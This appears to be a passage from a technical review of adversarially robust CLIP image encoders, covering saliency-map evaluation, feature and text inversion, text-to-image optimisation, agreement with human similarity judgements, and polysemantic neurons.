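A steep fall in accuracy indicates that the map marked informative pixels. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but without it, accuracy could fall either because the pixels mattered or because the network had never seen images with holes in them.

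Gong and colleagues ran ROAR on Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes), CUB-200 (bird species) and Caltech-256 (common objects), with three training runs per measurement. Accuracy fell faster with maps from the robust encoder than with maps from standard CLIP. This held for both simple gradients and Grad-CAM, and for both zero-shot classification and linear probing. Accuracy also fell faster with AFT's maps than with FARE's on the two datasets where they compared them.

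Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR gives better scores to blurrier saliency maps, a flaw that matters for this comparison. When they blurred maps with a Gaussian filter, which cannot add any information about the network, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot fill in a large hole. In a test on CUB-200 that used no saliency maps, deleting a random half of the pixels left an accuracy of 71%, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left 28%.

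The pixels deleted using standard CLIP's noisy gradient are scattered, much like the random half, while those deleted using the robust encoder's gradient are more clustered. Some of the improvement in ROAR could come from the shape of the deleted region alone. Blurring both encoders' maps to the same degree before running ROAR would help separate this effect from how well each gradient identifies important pixels.

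A deeper problem is that ROAR measures where the information in the dataset is, so a map can score well without showing what the network uses. In a toy example adapted from Song and colleagues, images have two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the left one. A map that always marks the left pixel gets a perfect ROAR score, because deleting that pixel destroys all information about the label, even if the network being explained uses only the right pixel.

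### Unfamiliar images, attention maps and LLaVA

Most of the evidence that the improvement carries over to other settings is qualitative, consisting of pictures for which Gong and colleagues gave no scores. They displayed simple gradients for medical images and fine-grained categories, none of which are ImageNet classes, and the robust encoder's gradients still had recognisable structure. They also applied AFT to an image classifier and two medical models, one for skin photographs and one for chest X-rays, and judged the saliency maps clearly better, with a larger improvement for transformers than for convolutional networks. A budget of 1/255 was enough for a visible improvement, and larger budgets made the gradients sparser.

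The same goes for the encoder's own attention maps, which show how strongly the class token attends to each patch in the last layer. Gong and colleagues found finer detail in them after AFT. Measuring this would be useful because attention maps don't involve gradients, so a change in them would be evidence that the encoder's forward computation had changed too.

For LLaVA, they combined the language model's attention with the image encoder's to map each word of an answer to parts of the image. The maps looked cleaner with the robust encoder. In one example, LLaVA described a cat that was not there, and the map for the word "cat" highlighted a black bag.

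Gong and colleagues also scored LLaVA's maps on 144 images. LLaVA was asked to name the class of each image, and they kept the best score among the maps for the few tokens of its answer. Pointing accuracy rose from 5.56% (8 images) with standard CLIP to 7.64% (11 images) with robust CLIP, and the energy score rose from 19.71% to 21.82%. A difference of three images is too small to establish an improvement, and both encoders do very badly. Gong and colleagues attribute the low scores to a known defect of vision transformers, which AFT does not fully remove, in which a few background patches acquire very large values and dominate the attention.

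### Does the encoder look elsewhere?

Gong and colleagues conclude that AFT makes CLIP rely on more human-interpretable concepts and focus on important features. Alternatively, standard CLIP may already have relied mostly on the object, and AFT may mainly have removed noise from the gradient.

The gains for the three kinds of map favour the noise explanation. If the encoder had begun to use different parts of the image, all three maps should have changed. Instead, the gain in pointing accuracy is smaller when the gradient passes through less of the encoder. It is 45 points for simple gradients, which pass through the whole encoder, 23 for Grad-CAM and less than one for Grad-ECLIP. Standard CLIP's Grad-ECLIP map, whose gradient passes through little of the encoder, already peaks on the object in 87% of images. The poor simple gradients of ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers to ViT-B/16's 12, also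 fit this pattern.

Grad-ECLIP had little room to improve on the pointing game, but its energy score and mask overlap started at 61% and 26%, far from the maximum, and each rose by only about two points. Grad-CAM's gain of 23 points is harder to explain by noise alone. Its gradient passes through little more than one layer, so the gain suggests that the features in the late layers changed as well. The noise explanation probably accounts for most of the gain for simple gradients, but not for everything AFT does.

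Robust CLIP's Grad-CAM maps also changed less when images were perturbed. Gong and colleagues added faint random noise to images and measured how similar the maps stayed, with 100% meaning identical. With noise of standard deviation 9/255, similarity fell to 70.58% for standard CLIP and only to 98.55% for robust CLIP. Ganz and Elad found something similar with deliberate attacks, which perturbed images by up to 8/255 to lower their similarity to a text such as "a cat" and raise it for "not a cat". Standard CLIP's maps changed greatly and CLIPAG's much less, though the paper shows this only in pictures.

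Although standard CLIP's gradient looks like noise, it correctly describes how the model's score responds to tiny changes in the image, which is why attacks that follow it succeed. Robust training changed that response. The saliency maps don't show whether it also changed which regions the encoder uses to recognise ordinary images.

One can test this more directly by damaging a region and watching accuracy. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise either to the object or to the background. If $a_{\text{obj}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$ are the accuracies under each kind of noise and $\bar a$ is their mean, a network's relative sensitivity to the object is

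$$\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that level of accuracy, which allows comparisons between networks with different overall robustness to noise. Adversarially trained ResNets were relatively *more* sensitive to the background than standard ones. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that sensitivity to the object fell further as the $\ell_2$ training budget rose. Moayeri and colleagues add that saliency maps alone did not reveal the trends they measured this way.

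These were image classifiers, and Moayeri and colleagues tested only standard CLIP, so robust CLIP might behave differently. But the result shows that a network's gradients can become more legible even as the network relies more on the background.

### Why a map that covers the object may still mislead

A saliency map is faithful if it marks the pixels that the network's output depends on. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would mark the water and score badly in the pointing game, while a map that marked the boat would score well but mislead the user. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that localisation scores do not measure faithfulness.

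They measured faithfulness separately, by deleting pixels from an image in the order given by the map, inserting them in the same order, and recording CLIP's accuracy along the way. The score is the average accuracy during insertion minus the average during deletion, so higher is better. Unlike ROAR, this tests the original network, but it does so on unnatural images. The pointing game and the faithfulness score can rank methods differently. Among older methods for standard CLIP, GAME beat MaskCLIP in the pointing game, 47% to 40%, but MaskCLIP had the better faithfulness score, 0.049 to 0.025. Grad-ECLIP was the best on both (89% and 0.137), which gives some reason to trust its maps of the image regions standard CLIP uses.

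For adversarial training, the closest measurements come from ordinary image classifiers. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared standard and adversarially trained convolutional networks on three datasets. The faithfulness of the simple gradient, scored with a measure related to ROAR, was 0.22, 0.20 and 0.13 for the standard networks and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.13 for the robust ones. A method that averages gradients along a path from a black image improved on two of the three datasets. The study also asked 65 graduate students to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the simple gradient made them trust the classification. Their average rating was 2.02 for the standard networks and 3.08 for the robust ones. Song and colleagues found that this faithfulness measure also favours blurry maps, so the small differences deserve little weight, but the students'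 trust clearly rose more than the measured faithfulness did.

In a user study by Gong and colleagues, twenty people saw a photograph with four Grad-CAM maps, each for a different class whose name was hidden, and had to pick the map for the correct class. When CLIP had classified the image correctly, people were right 73% of the time with standard CLIP and 74% with robust CLIP. When CLIP had misclassified it, they were right 40% of the time with standard CLIP and 65% with robust CLIP. Gong and colleagues explain that the robust encoder, given the name of the true class, produces a convincing map for it even after scoring another class higher. Such a map helps a person find the object but gives little hint of why the encoder scored the wrong class higher. The participants also tended to pick the sparsest map.

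## Images made by optimising pixels against a CLIP encoder

One can follow the gradient for hundreds of small steps, recomputing it after each, instead of displaying a single gradient. The final image then depends on the encoder's responses at every step.

Optimising an image from plain grey is a harder test of legibility than computing the gradient for a photograph. The gradient for a photograph of a dog may look like a dog partly because the photograph already contains the dog's outline. Plain grey contains no outline, so a dog in the final image must come from the encoder and the target. The optimiser also makes whichever changes raise the score fastest. If adding noise does that, the final image will be noise, even if every gradient along the way contained a faint trace of a dog.

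### Feature inversion and text inversion

Feature inversion takes the embedding $\phi(x)$ of a photograph $x$ and looks for an image $\hat x$ with the same embedding. Text inversion does this with the embedding $\psi(t)$ of a text $t$. The two objectives are

$$\max_{\hat x}\;\cos\big(\phi(\hat x),\phi(x)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\hat x}\;\cos\big(\phi(\hat x),\psi(t)\big).$$

Croce and colleagues solved both with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

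1. Start from a grey image, with every pixel value at 0.5 plus random noise of at most 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the similarity with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the pixels in the direction that raises the similarity.
4. If the total change from the start has an $\ell_2$ length above 100, shrink it to 100. Clip any pixel value that falls outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat, for 500 steps in all.

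Nothing in the objective rewards natural-looking images. The limit of 100 is weak because it lets every pixel value change by about a quarter of the brightness range. It is also about 16 times the length of the largest perturbation in these encoders' adversarial training, which used a budget of 4/255. The loop therefore tests the encoder on images far outside the region that training covered.

By the chain rule, each gradient equals $J^\top v$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels and $v$ depends on the target. $J$ has one row for each entry of the embedding, so at any one image, the gradients for every target, whether a photograph or a sentence, are weighted sums of the same few hundred rows. If those rows look like noise when viewed as images, a gradient step towards any target is unlikely to be legible.

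### What the inverted images contain

Croce and colleagues used ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional image encoder that reduces 150,528 pixel values to an embedding of 640 numbers. Feature inversion with standard CLIP produced images that looked like noise. With TeCoA and FARE encoders, it recovered the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes details as small as written text. TeCoA's images were slightly sharper than FARE's. Inverting a version of DINO fine-tuned with FARE for robustness also recovered features of the original, but the images often showed a grid of squares. Croce and colleagues think the grid appears because DINO divides the image into patches, which ConvNeXt-B does not do.

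Images optimised from different random starts differed mainly in small shifts and left-right mirroring. The robust embedding apparently encodes what a scene contains more reliably than exactly where things are or which way they face.

Text inversion also produced noise with standard CLIP and recognisable content with robust CLIP, including famous paintings and public figures. But its images were less realistic than those from feature inversion. Croce and colleagues suspect this is due to the modality gap, CLIP's tendency to place image and text embeddings in separate regions of the shared space. Feature inversion targets a photograph's embedding, which the photograph itself matches exactly, but there may be no natural image that matches a sentence's embedding. In that case, the optimiser can keep raising the similarity by making the image stranger.

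To quantify feature inversion, Croce and colleagues reconstructed 100 COCO photographs with each of five encoders, then used all five to measure the cosine similarity between each reconstruction and its original.

| Encoder used for reconstruction | Measured by standard CLIP | By TeCoA | By FARE | By standard DINO | By robust DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
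| TeCoA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| FARE | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Standard DINO | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Every encoder scores its own reconstructions at 0.99 or 1.00, an almost perfect match to the photograph. Standard CLIP's noise is therefore not a failure of the optimiser. Standard CLIP scores the recognisable images from TeCoA and FARE much lower, at 0.64 and 0.70.

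The scores from unrelated encoders are more informative. Standard DINO scores the images from standard CLIP at 0.07, those from TeCoA at 0.49 and those from FARE at 0.43. Robust DINO also scores TeCoA's images higher than FARE's, which is consistent with TeCoA's looking sharper. Standard CLIP scores FARE's images higher, probably because FARE's training keeps its embeddings close to standard CLIP's. The table doesn't show whether robust DINO's images are better or worse than robust CLIP's, because each of the five encoders belongs to one of the two families being compared.

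Scores can be compared within a column but not across columns. TeCoA gives 0.64 even to the noise produced with standard CLIP, so its 0.82 for robust DINO is less impressive than it looks. A column of scores for pairs of unrelated photographs would have been a useful baseline.

### Generating pictures from captions

Ganz and Elad tested CLIPAG for making pictures from text. One test used CLIPDraw, which reshapes a set of curves until the drawing matches a text according to CLIP. CLIPDraw normally scores many randomly altered copies of the drawing at each step, because its results tend to be unrecognisable without these augmentations. Ganz and Elad ran it on 100 prompts with each encoder, with and without augmentations.

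A model trained on human ratings estimated each drawing's attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 10. Two other CLIP models also matched each drawing to one of the 100 prompts, where a random guess would be correct 1% of the time.

| Encoder | Augmentations | Attractiveness | Correct prompt, ConvNeXt judge | Correct prompt, ViT-H/14 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | No | 3.70 | 2% | 1% |
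| CLIPAG | No | 3.98 | 19% | 32% |
| Standard CLIP | Yes | 4.14 | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 4.31 | 52% | 72% |

Without augmentations, standard CLIP's drawings score at chance level, and CLIPAG's score far better. Standard CLIP with augmentations beats CLIPAG without them on every measure in the table, so augmentations help standard CLIP more than robust training does. When both encoders have augmentations, CLIPAG leads by 21 points under one judge and 2 under the other.

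CLIPAG also helped slightly when it guided VQGAN, a pretrained image generator. On 100 COCO captions, the average image-caption similarity, measured by a third CLIP model and multiplied by 100, was 34.3 with CLIPAG and 33.4 with standard CLIP.

Ganz and Elad then removed the generator and optimised pixels directly. They fitted a simple statistical model to images of 16 by 16 pixels, drew blurry samples from it, and enlarged the one that best matched the caption. They took 1,000 gradient steps from this starting image, averaging over augmented copies at each step. CLIPAG could also produce meaningful images from random noise. The similarity score on the same 100 captions was 36.8, higher than with VQGAN.

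An image can get a high similarity score by matching its caption, even if it doesn't look real. Realism has to be measured separately, for example with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. On 30,000 COCO captions, CLIPAG's FID was 42.3, compared with 27.5 for the original DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE, both purpose-built generators. DALL-E has about 80 times as many parameters as CLIPAG. Ganz and Elad note that many of CLIPAG's images look like cartoons, and that some spell out a word from the caption, such as "fiesta", instead of only depicting it.

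### What the robust gradients still lack

In a follow-up paper, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) argued that CLIPAG needs augmentations because its gradients are not informative enough to produce realistic images from a single view. They retrained CLIPAG with a larger ConvNeXt encoder and reported an FID of 47.6 with augmentations and 82.0 without.

Adversarial training leaves this gap because all its perturbed images lie close to real photographs. It teaches the encoder not to score a good image low after a tiny change. It includes no examples of bad images with high scores, and an optimiser that starts from grey or noise can easily produce such an image.

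Ganz and Elad's new method, CLIP-JEM, adds such examples to the training. For each caption, it starts from random noise and follows the encoder's current gradients for a few steps to generate an image. A second loss then trains the encoder to score the real image for that caption above the generated one. Like CLIPAG, CLIP-JEM also has an adversarial loss, and the text encoder stays frozen. (The "energy" in the title is the negative of the cosine similarity, so a well-matched pair has low energy.)

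With the same large ConvNeXt encoder, CLIP-JEM reached an FID of 26.7 without augmentations, in only 50 steps. The encoder's architecture still had a large effect, with an FID of 68.3 for ViT-B/32 and 34.8 for a ConvNeXt of the same size.

A small change to a pure noise image can make standard CLIP score it as highly as a good picture, so optimising pixels against standard CLIP need not produce a recognisable picture. Both kinds of training address this weakness. In one test, standard CLIP gave good edited photographs an average similarity of 0.303 to their target texts, and gave noise images 0.203. An attack of at most 2/255 raised the noise images' score to 0.304. For CLIP-JEM, the attack raised it only from 0.091 to 0.096, less than half that model's score for the good images.

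### Legible images from standard CLIP

The CLIPDraw scores suggest that robust training is not necessary for legible images. Croce and colleagues found the same for pixels, since text inversion gave interpretable images even with standard CLIP when they averaged over 32 augmented copies at each step. Robust CLIP's images were still clearly better, with much less fine-grained noise. Croce and colleagues prefer the plain loop because it tests the similarity measure people use in practice, which doesn't average over augmented copies.

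Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, relied on augmentations throughout. Their objective is

$$\max_x\;\cos\big(\phi(A(x)),\psi(t)\big)+R(x),$$

where $A$ randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and recolours the image and sometimes adds noise. A noise pattern that raises the score only when its pixels line up exactly with the encoder's patches stops working once $A$ has shifted or rotated it. A picture of a dog survives these changes, so the optimiser has to build something closer to a dog. The regularisation term $R$ discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels. Kazemi and colleagues also began with an image of 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it twice during 3,400 steps, so that coarse shapes formed before fine detail was possible.

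Standard CLIP then produced recognisable celebrities and unusual combinations such as a panda working as a mad scientist. But the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" gave a big kitten chasing a small dog, which suggests that the embedding records the words better than the relations between them.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis*, by contrast, mainly changes how the optimiser represents the image. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write the image as a sum of components $P_r$ at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

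$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts all the components at once, which favours smooth shapes. In the component of 7 by 7 pixels, each pixel covers a block of 32 by 32 in the full image, so its gradient is roughly the sum of 1,024 pixel gradients. That sum is 1,024 times a typical pixel gradient if they all have the same sign, but only about 32 times if their signs are random. Coarse structure that the encoder responds to consistently therefore grows much faster than noise.

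The finest component can still represent any image, including the noise that plain optimisation finds, but the optimiser tends to reach other solutions first. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why this works so well. They also needed random shifts and added noise, and found that neither these nor the multiple resolutions were enough alone. Some CLIP models gave poor images for no obvious reason.

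Their method recovered a photograph's main objects, colours and layout when given its embedding of 512 numbers instead of a text. The results are selected pictures without scores, but they show similar kinds of content to those Croce and colleagues recovered from robust CLIP.

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, replaced the pixels with an implicit neural representation, a small network $f_\omega(i,j)$ that maps a pixel's coordinates to its colour. The optimiser changes the weights $\omega$, following a schedule that moves from the layers that control coarse structure to those that control fine detail. In a test on 1,000 captions, removing this schedule worsened the FID from 107.1 to 185.1, and striped artefacts appeared almost at once.

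Their full method also uses real photographs, starting from a blurred one with a similar caption and pulling the result towards the embeddings of related ones. To reduce the modality gap, it rotates the text embedding towards the image embeddings. The evidence for this rotation is weak. In the same test on 1,000 captions, the version without the rotation also lacked the schedule, and its FID of 111.3 was much better than the 185.1 from removing only the schedule. A "Plain" variant omits both the photographs and the rotation and starts from random weights, so it cannot isolate the rotation's effect either, but it is the better test of what CLIP itself contributes.

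The table below gives FID scores on COCO captions. D'Orazio and colleagues measured the methods for standard CLIP on 10,000 captions, and Ganz and Elad measured CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM on 30,000. Smaller samples tend to give a somewhat higher FID, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| Encoder | Help for the optimiser | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | Several resolutions at once | 161.8 |
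| Standard CLIP | Augmentations, smoothness penalty and rising resolution | 140.1 |
| Three standard CLIP models together | Several resolutions at once | 121.6 |
| Standard CLIP | Implicit representation, Plain variant | 92.7 |
| Standard CLIP | Implicit representation with real photographs | 72.5 |
| CLIPAG, large ConvNeXt | None | 82.0 |
| CLIPAG, large ConvNeXt | Augmentations | 47.6 |
| CLIPAG, ViT-B/32 | Augmentations | 42.3 |
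| CLIP-JEM, large ConvNeXt | None | 26.7 |

The best FID for standard CLIP without real photographs is 92.7, not far from CLIPAG's 82.0 without augmentations, even though CLIPAG had the larger encoder. With augmentations, CLIPAG has a much better FID than every method for standard CLIP. Fort and Whitaker's selected pictures give a more favourable impression of their method than its scores do, since it has the worst FID in the table when it uses a single encoder.

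### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (2025) supplies the strongest constraint of all. It makes images for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about CLIP, but it shows how much a constraint can do. For each class, it takes 50 real photographs and records the classifier's internal activations. It then optimises an image so that its activations have the same distribution. For one channel of one layer, with $z_{(k)}$ the $k$-th smallest activation across the positions in the new image and $\bar y_{(k)}$ the average $k$-th smallest activation in the photographs, it minimises

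$$\sum_k\big(z_{(k)}-\bar y_{(k)}\big)^2.$$

Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so the new image must contain similar amounts of each feature but can arrange them differently.

A standard CLIP model, used only for evaluation, correctly classified 66.6% of the images that *VITAL* made from a ResNet-50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. The figure for an earlier method, MACO, was 12.9%. Two user studies also found the images from *VITAL* easier to understand. But much of their content may come from the 50 photographs. Corrupting some of these lowered CLIP's accuracy, to 47.3% in the worst case tested. An image from *VITAL* is therefore poor evidence of what the original classifier's output alone contains.

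### What standard CLIP already holds

The methods for standard CLIP differ in how much content they add from outside CLIP. Retrieved photographs can supply objects and layouts. Random shifts, smoothness penalties and multiple resolutions contain no information about what a panda looks like, so when optimisation with only these constraints produces an image of a panda, the panda's appearance must come from CLIP.

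Kazemi and colleagues inverted CLIP models that shared a ResNet-50 architecture but were trained on 400 million, 15 million or 12 million image-text pairs. The models trained on the two smaller datasets produced much poorer images. The datasets differed in more than size, but the comparison shows that image quality depends on what the encoder has learned as well as on the optimiser.

Standard CLIP's embedding therefore holds a good deal of information about subjects, colours, layout and style, and an optimiser can recover it by following the encoder's gradients. FARE supports this conclusion, because training an encoder to keep its original embeddings of ImageNet photographs is very unlikely to have taught it to recognise famous paintings. Croce and colleagues likewise attribute this knowledge to CLIP's original training.

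Written words appear in images made with both robust and standard CLIP models. Images made with CLIPAG contained parts of their captions, and Fort and Whitaker had to steer standard CLIP's images away from text by adding the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to the objective with a negative weight.

Robust training mainly makes it harder for an optimiser to raise the score without producing anything recognisable. With standard CLIP, the optimiser can easily reach a near-perfect match using noise unless outside constraints prevent it. Noise is much less effective against robust CLIP, so even plain gradient steps produce recognisable content. The constraints do not fully replace robust training, because a difference remains when both models are given identical augmentations. Some of that difference could come from the encoder's features as well as its response to noise, and the two cannot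 be separated using these images alone.

The robust CLIP images described here were all made using whole embeddings, which combine the activity of many neurons. Optimisation could therefore produce a clear picture of a dog even if every neuron in the encoder also responded to something unrelated, as long as the combination was specific to dogs. Visualising a single neuron would require maximising its activation instead of the similarity to a photograph or text. *VITAL* includes such images for neurons in a standard ResNet-50, and people had low confidence in interpreting some of them, even though real photographs guided the optimisation.

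## Tests that do not use gradients: similarity judgements and single neurons

Saliency maps and optimised images both depend on gradients, and a network's gradients can change a great deal while its outputs hardly change. For example, the function $f(u)=u+0.001\sin(10{,}000u)$ never differs from $u$ by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, while the slope of $u$ is 1 everywhere. If adversarial training only removed ripples like this sine term from CLIP's image encoder, the gradients could become legible while the embeddings of ordinary photographs stayed almost the same.

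A test that uses only the forward pass, the computation that turns an image into an embedding, can show whether adversarial training changed more than the model's gradients. Researchers have tested robust CLIP this way by comparing its similarity scores with human judgements and by recording which images activate single neurons.

### Choosing the more similar image

In a two-alternative choice task, a person sees a reference image and two others, and picks the one that looks more like the reference. Croce and colleagues gave image encoders the same task. The encoder's choice is the image $x_i$ with the higher cosine similarity $\cos(\phi(x_{\text{ref}}),\phi(x_i))$, so the test uses no text. The encoder's score is the percentage of its choices that match the human ones, and random guessing would score 50%.

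They used two datasets. NIGHTS contains high-resolution synthetic images that differ in things like pose, perspective, colour, object shape and the number of items. BAPPS contains 64 by 64 pixel patches of real photographs, distorted in various ways. The robust encoders were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives scores in percent for the encoders before and after extra training on NIGHTS.

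| Encoder | Trained on NIGHTS | NIGHTS: standard | NIGHTS: FARE | NIGHTS: TeCoA | BAPPS: standard | BAPPS: FARE | BAPPS: TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | No | 81.7 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | No | 85.1 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 69.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 85.1 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 68.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
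| ViT-B/32 | Yes | 94.8 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 94.5 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 74.7 |

Without the extra training, the robust encoders beat standard CLIP in every comparison, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. This is unusual because adversarial training normally lowers performance on unaltered images, as it did when Croce and colleagues tested the same encoders on classification.

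TeCoA's improvement could come partly from the ImageNet labels used in its training, but labels can't explain FARE's improvement because FARE doesn't use them. A version of DINO trained with FARE also improved, from 90.2% to 90.9% on NIGHTS and from 71.5% to 74.4% on BAPPS, so the effect does not depend on CLIP's text training. Something about making these embeddings robust to perturbations seems to bring them closer to human judgements.

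### New information or a different weighting?

Croce and colleagues did the extra training on NIGHTS with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable correction to the network's large weight matrices. They trained on the human choices, without adversarial perturbations. The three ConvNeXt-B encoders rose from 87.2%, 90.6% and 92.3% to 95.4%, 95.3% and 95.0%, so standard CLIP no longer trailed the other two.

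The simplest reading is that standard CLIP already had the information that NIGHTS requires but gave it too little weight. Reweighting an embedding's entries can reverse a similarity judgement without adding any information. Suppose an embedding had two entries, one for shape and one for a fine texture that people ignore. Image A differs from the reference by 1 in shape and 3 in texture, and image B by 2 in shape and 1 in texture. The squared distances are $1+9=10$ for A and $4+1=5$ for B, so B counts as more similar. Halving the texture entry changes the squared distances to $1+2.25=3.25$ for A and $4+0.25=4.25$ for B, so A now counts as more similar.

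Croce and colleagues suggest something similar, that adversarial training suppresses features that a tiny perturbation can change and so emphasises more robust ones, which are more likely to correspond to meaningful content. The classification results also fit, because the encoder became much worse at recognising flower species and satellite images and so has probably lost information overall.

But equal scores after LoRA do not prove reweighting. LoRA changed the whole network, so it could have recovered information that was present in earlier layers but missing from the original embedding. Croce and colleagues also describe NIGHTS as fairly easy, and scores near 95% may hide remaining differences. In a stricter test, they left the encoder unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it. TeCoA's ConvNeXt-B still beat an ensemble of three standard encoders, so training a small network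 on the standard embeddings was not enough to remove the robust encoder's advantage.

The BAPPS results are harder to interpret. After the training on NIGHTS, the robust ConvNeXt-B encoders still led by more than 3 points on BAPPS, but nobody had trained standard CLIP on BAPPS itself, so the remaining gap doesn't show that standard CLIP lacked the information. The distortions in BAPPS also change low-level image detail, and adversarial training directly reduces an encoder's response to some changes of that sort. An encoder that had only become smoother would therefore probably score higher on BAPPS too. NIGHTS is better evidence of a broader change because its images differ in visible content, although they presumably also differ in fine details that people overlook.

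A model can agree with people without being robust. Standard ConvNeXt-B matched 95.4% of human choices after LoRA fine-tuning, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% when an attacker could alter the reference image by up to 4/255. Under the same attack, the FARE and TeCoA versions scored 85.6% and 87.2%, up from 74.3% and 81.9% before LoRA, even though LoRA used only clean images. Croce and colleagues speculate that the task needs only a few features, which adversarial training had already made robust, and that LoRA reduced the influence of the other features.

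A higher score on NIGHTS does not make an encoder better at judging similarity in general. Croce and colleagues also used the encoders to detect pornographic images, by giving each test image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled examples. Standard ConvNeXt-B classified 89.4% of safe and 91.6% of unsafe images correctly, and FARE did about as well (88.6% and 92.2%). TeCoA was the best of the three on NIGHTS but classified only 74.2% and 79.0% correctly. Training the FARE encoder on NIGHTS lowered its results to 78.4% and 85.0%.

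Gong and colleagues tried a different forward-pass measure on AFT. They grouped ImageNet's classes into 66 categories and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output. They measured the entropy of its predictions within the correct category, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over related classes, such as several breeds of dog. The entropy rose only from 2.06 to 2.09, too little to show that the encoder had learned much about which classes resemble each other.

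### Generative training and agreement with people

Adversarial training is one of several ways to make a network agree better with people. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the training objective while keeping the architecture and data fixed. They used joint energy-based models, in which one network acts both as a classifier and as a model of which images are likely. If $f(x)_y$ is the network's score for class $y$, then

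$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)_{y'}}},\qquad p(x)\propto\sum_y e^{f(x)_y}.$$

Discriminative training raises the probability of the correct label, and generative training raises the probability of real images. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the mixture of the two, from purely discriminative at 0 to purely generative at 1. CLIP-JEM, the text-to-image method of Ganz and Elad, applies a related idea to CLIP.

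Chang Ortega and colleagues compared 11 mixtures with people on six benchmarks. An intermediate mixture came closest to human behaviour on each benchmark. The best $\alpha$ was about 0.6 for BAPPS and 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks. It was 0.8 for reproducing how much people disagree about ambiguous images, and 0.3 for marking the image regions that people find informative.

Unsurprisingly, a purely generative model does badly on benchmarks that require a label, because it never learns to assign labels. A mixture also did best on BAPPS and the gloss task, which are fairer tests of a generative model. People's judgements are not fully consistent, which limits the achievable score on the BAPPS choice task to about 83%, so robust CLIP's 74% leaves room for improvement.

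This comparison did not include CLIP or vary adversarial training, so it bears only indirectly on robust CLIP. It does show that the training objective alone can change how closely a model agrees with people. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite Wolff and colleagues (2026), who found that blurring away fine detail in an ordinary classifier's input reproduces part of the human-like behaviour that others had credited to generative training. If ignoring fine detail is enough to make a classifier more human-like, it could also explain part of robust CLIP's improvement.

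### What neurons in standard CLIP respond to

Similarity scores and the optimised images both use the whole embedding, so they can't show whether single neurons have become easier to understand. A useful baseline is the degree to which single neurons in standard CLIP respond to several unrelated concepts.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied neurons in ViT-B/32. A neuron here is one unit in the small network that follows each attention layer. Most of these neurons affect the embedding indirectly, through later attention layers. Gandelsman and colleagues added up the contributions along those paths and found that each neuron pushes the embedding roughly along one fixed direction $r_n$, by an amount that depends on the image. Because text embeddings share the same space, they could describe this direction with texts:

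$$r_n\approx\sum_j\gamma_j\,\psi(t_j),$$

where only a few of the coefficients $\gamma_j$ differ from zero.

The descriptions of a single neuron often mixed unrelated concepts. One neuron's top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top longer descriptions included a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit. The method could exaggerate this, since it returns as many texts as the researcher asks for, even for a neuron with a single meaning. The images on which the neurons had the largest effect are a separate check, and they also showed unrelated things, such as cars and boats. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, so a neuron can be highly selective and still polysemantic.

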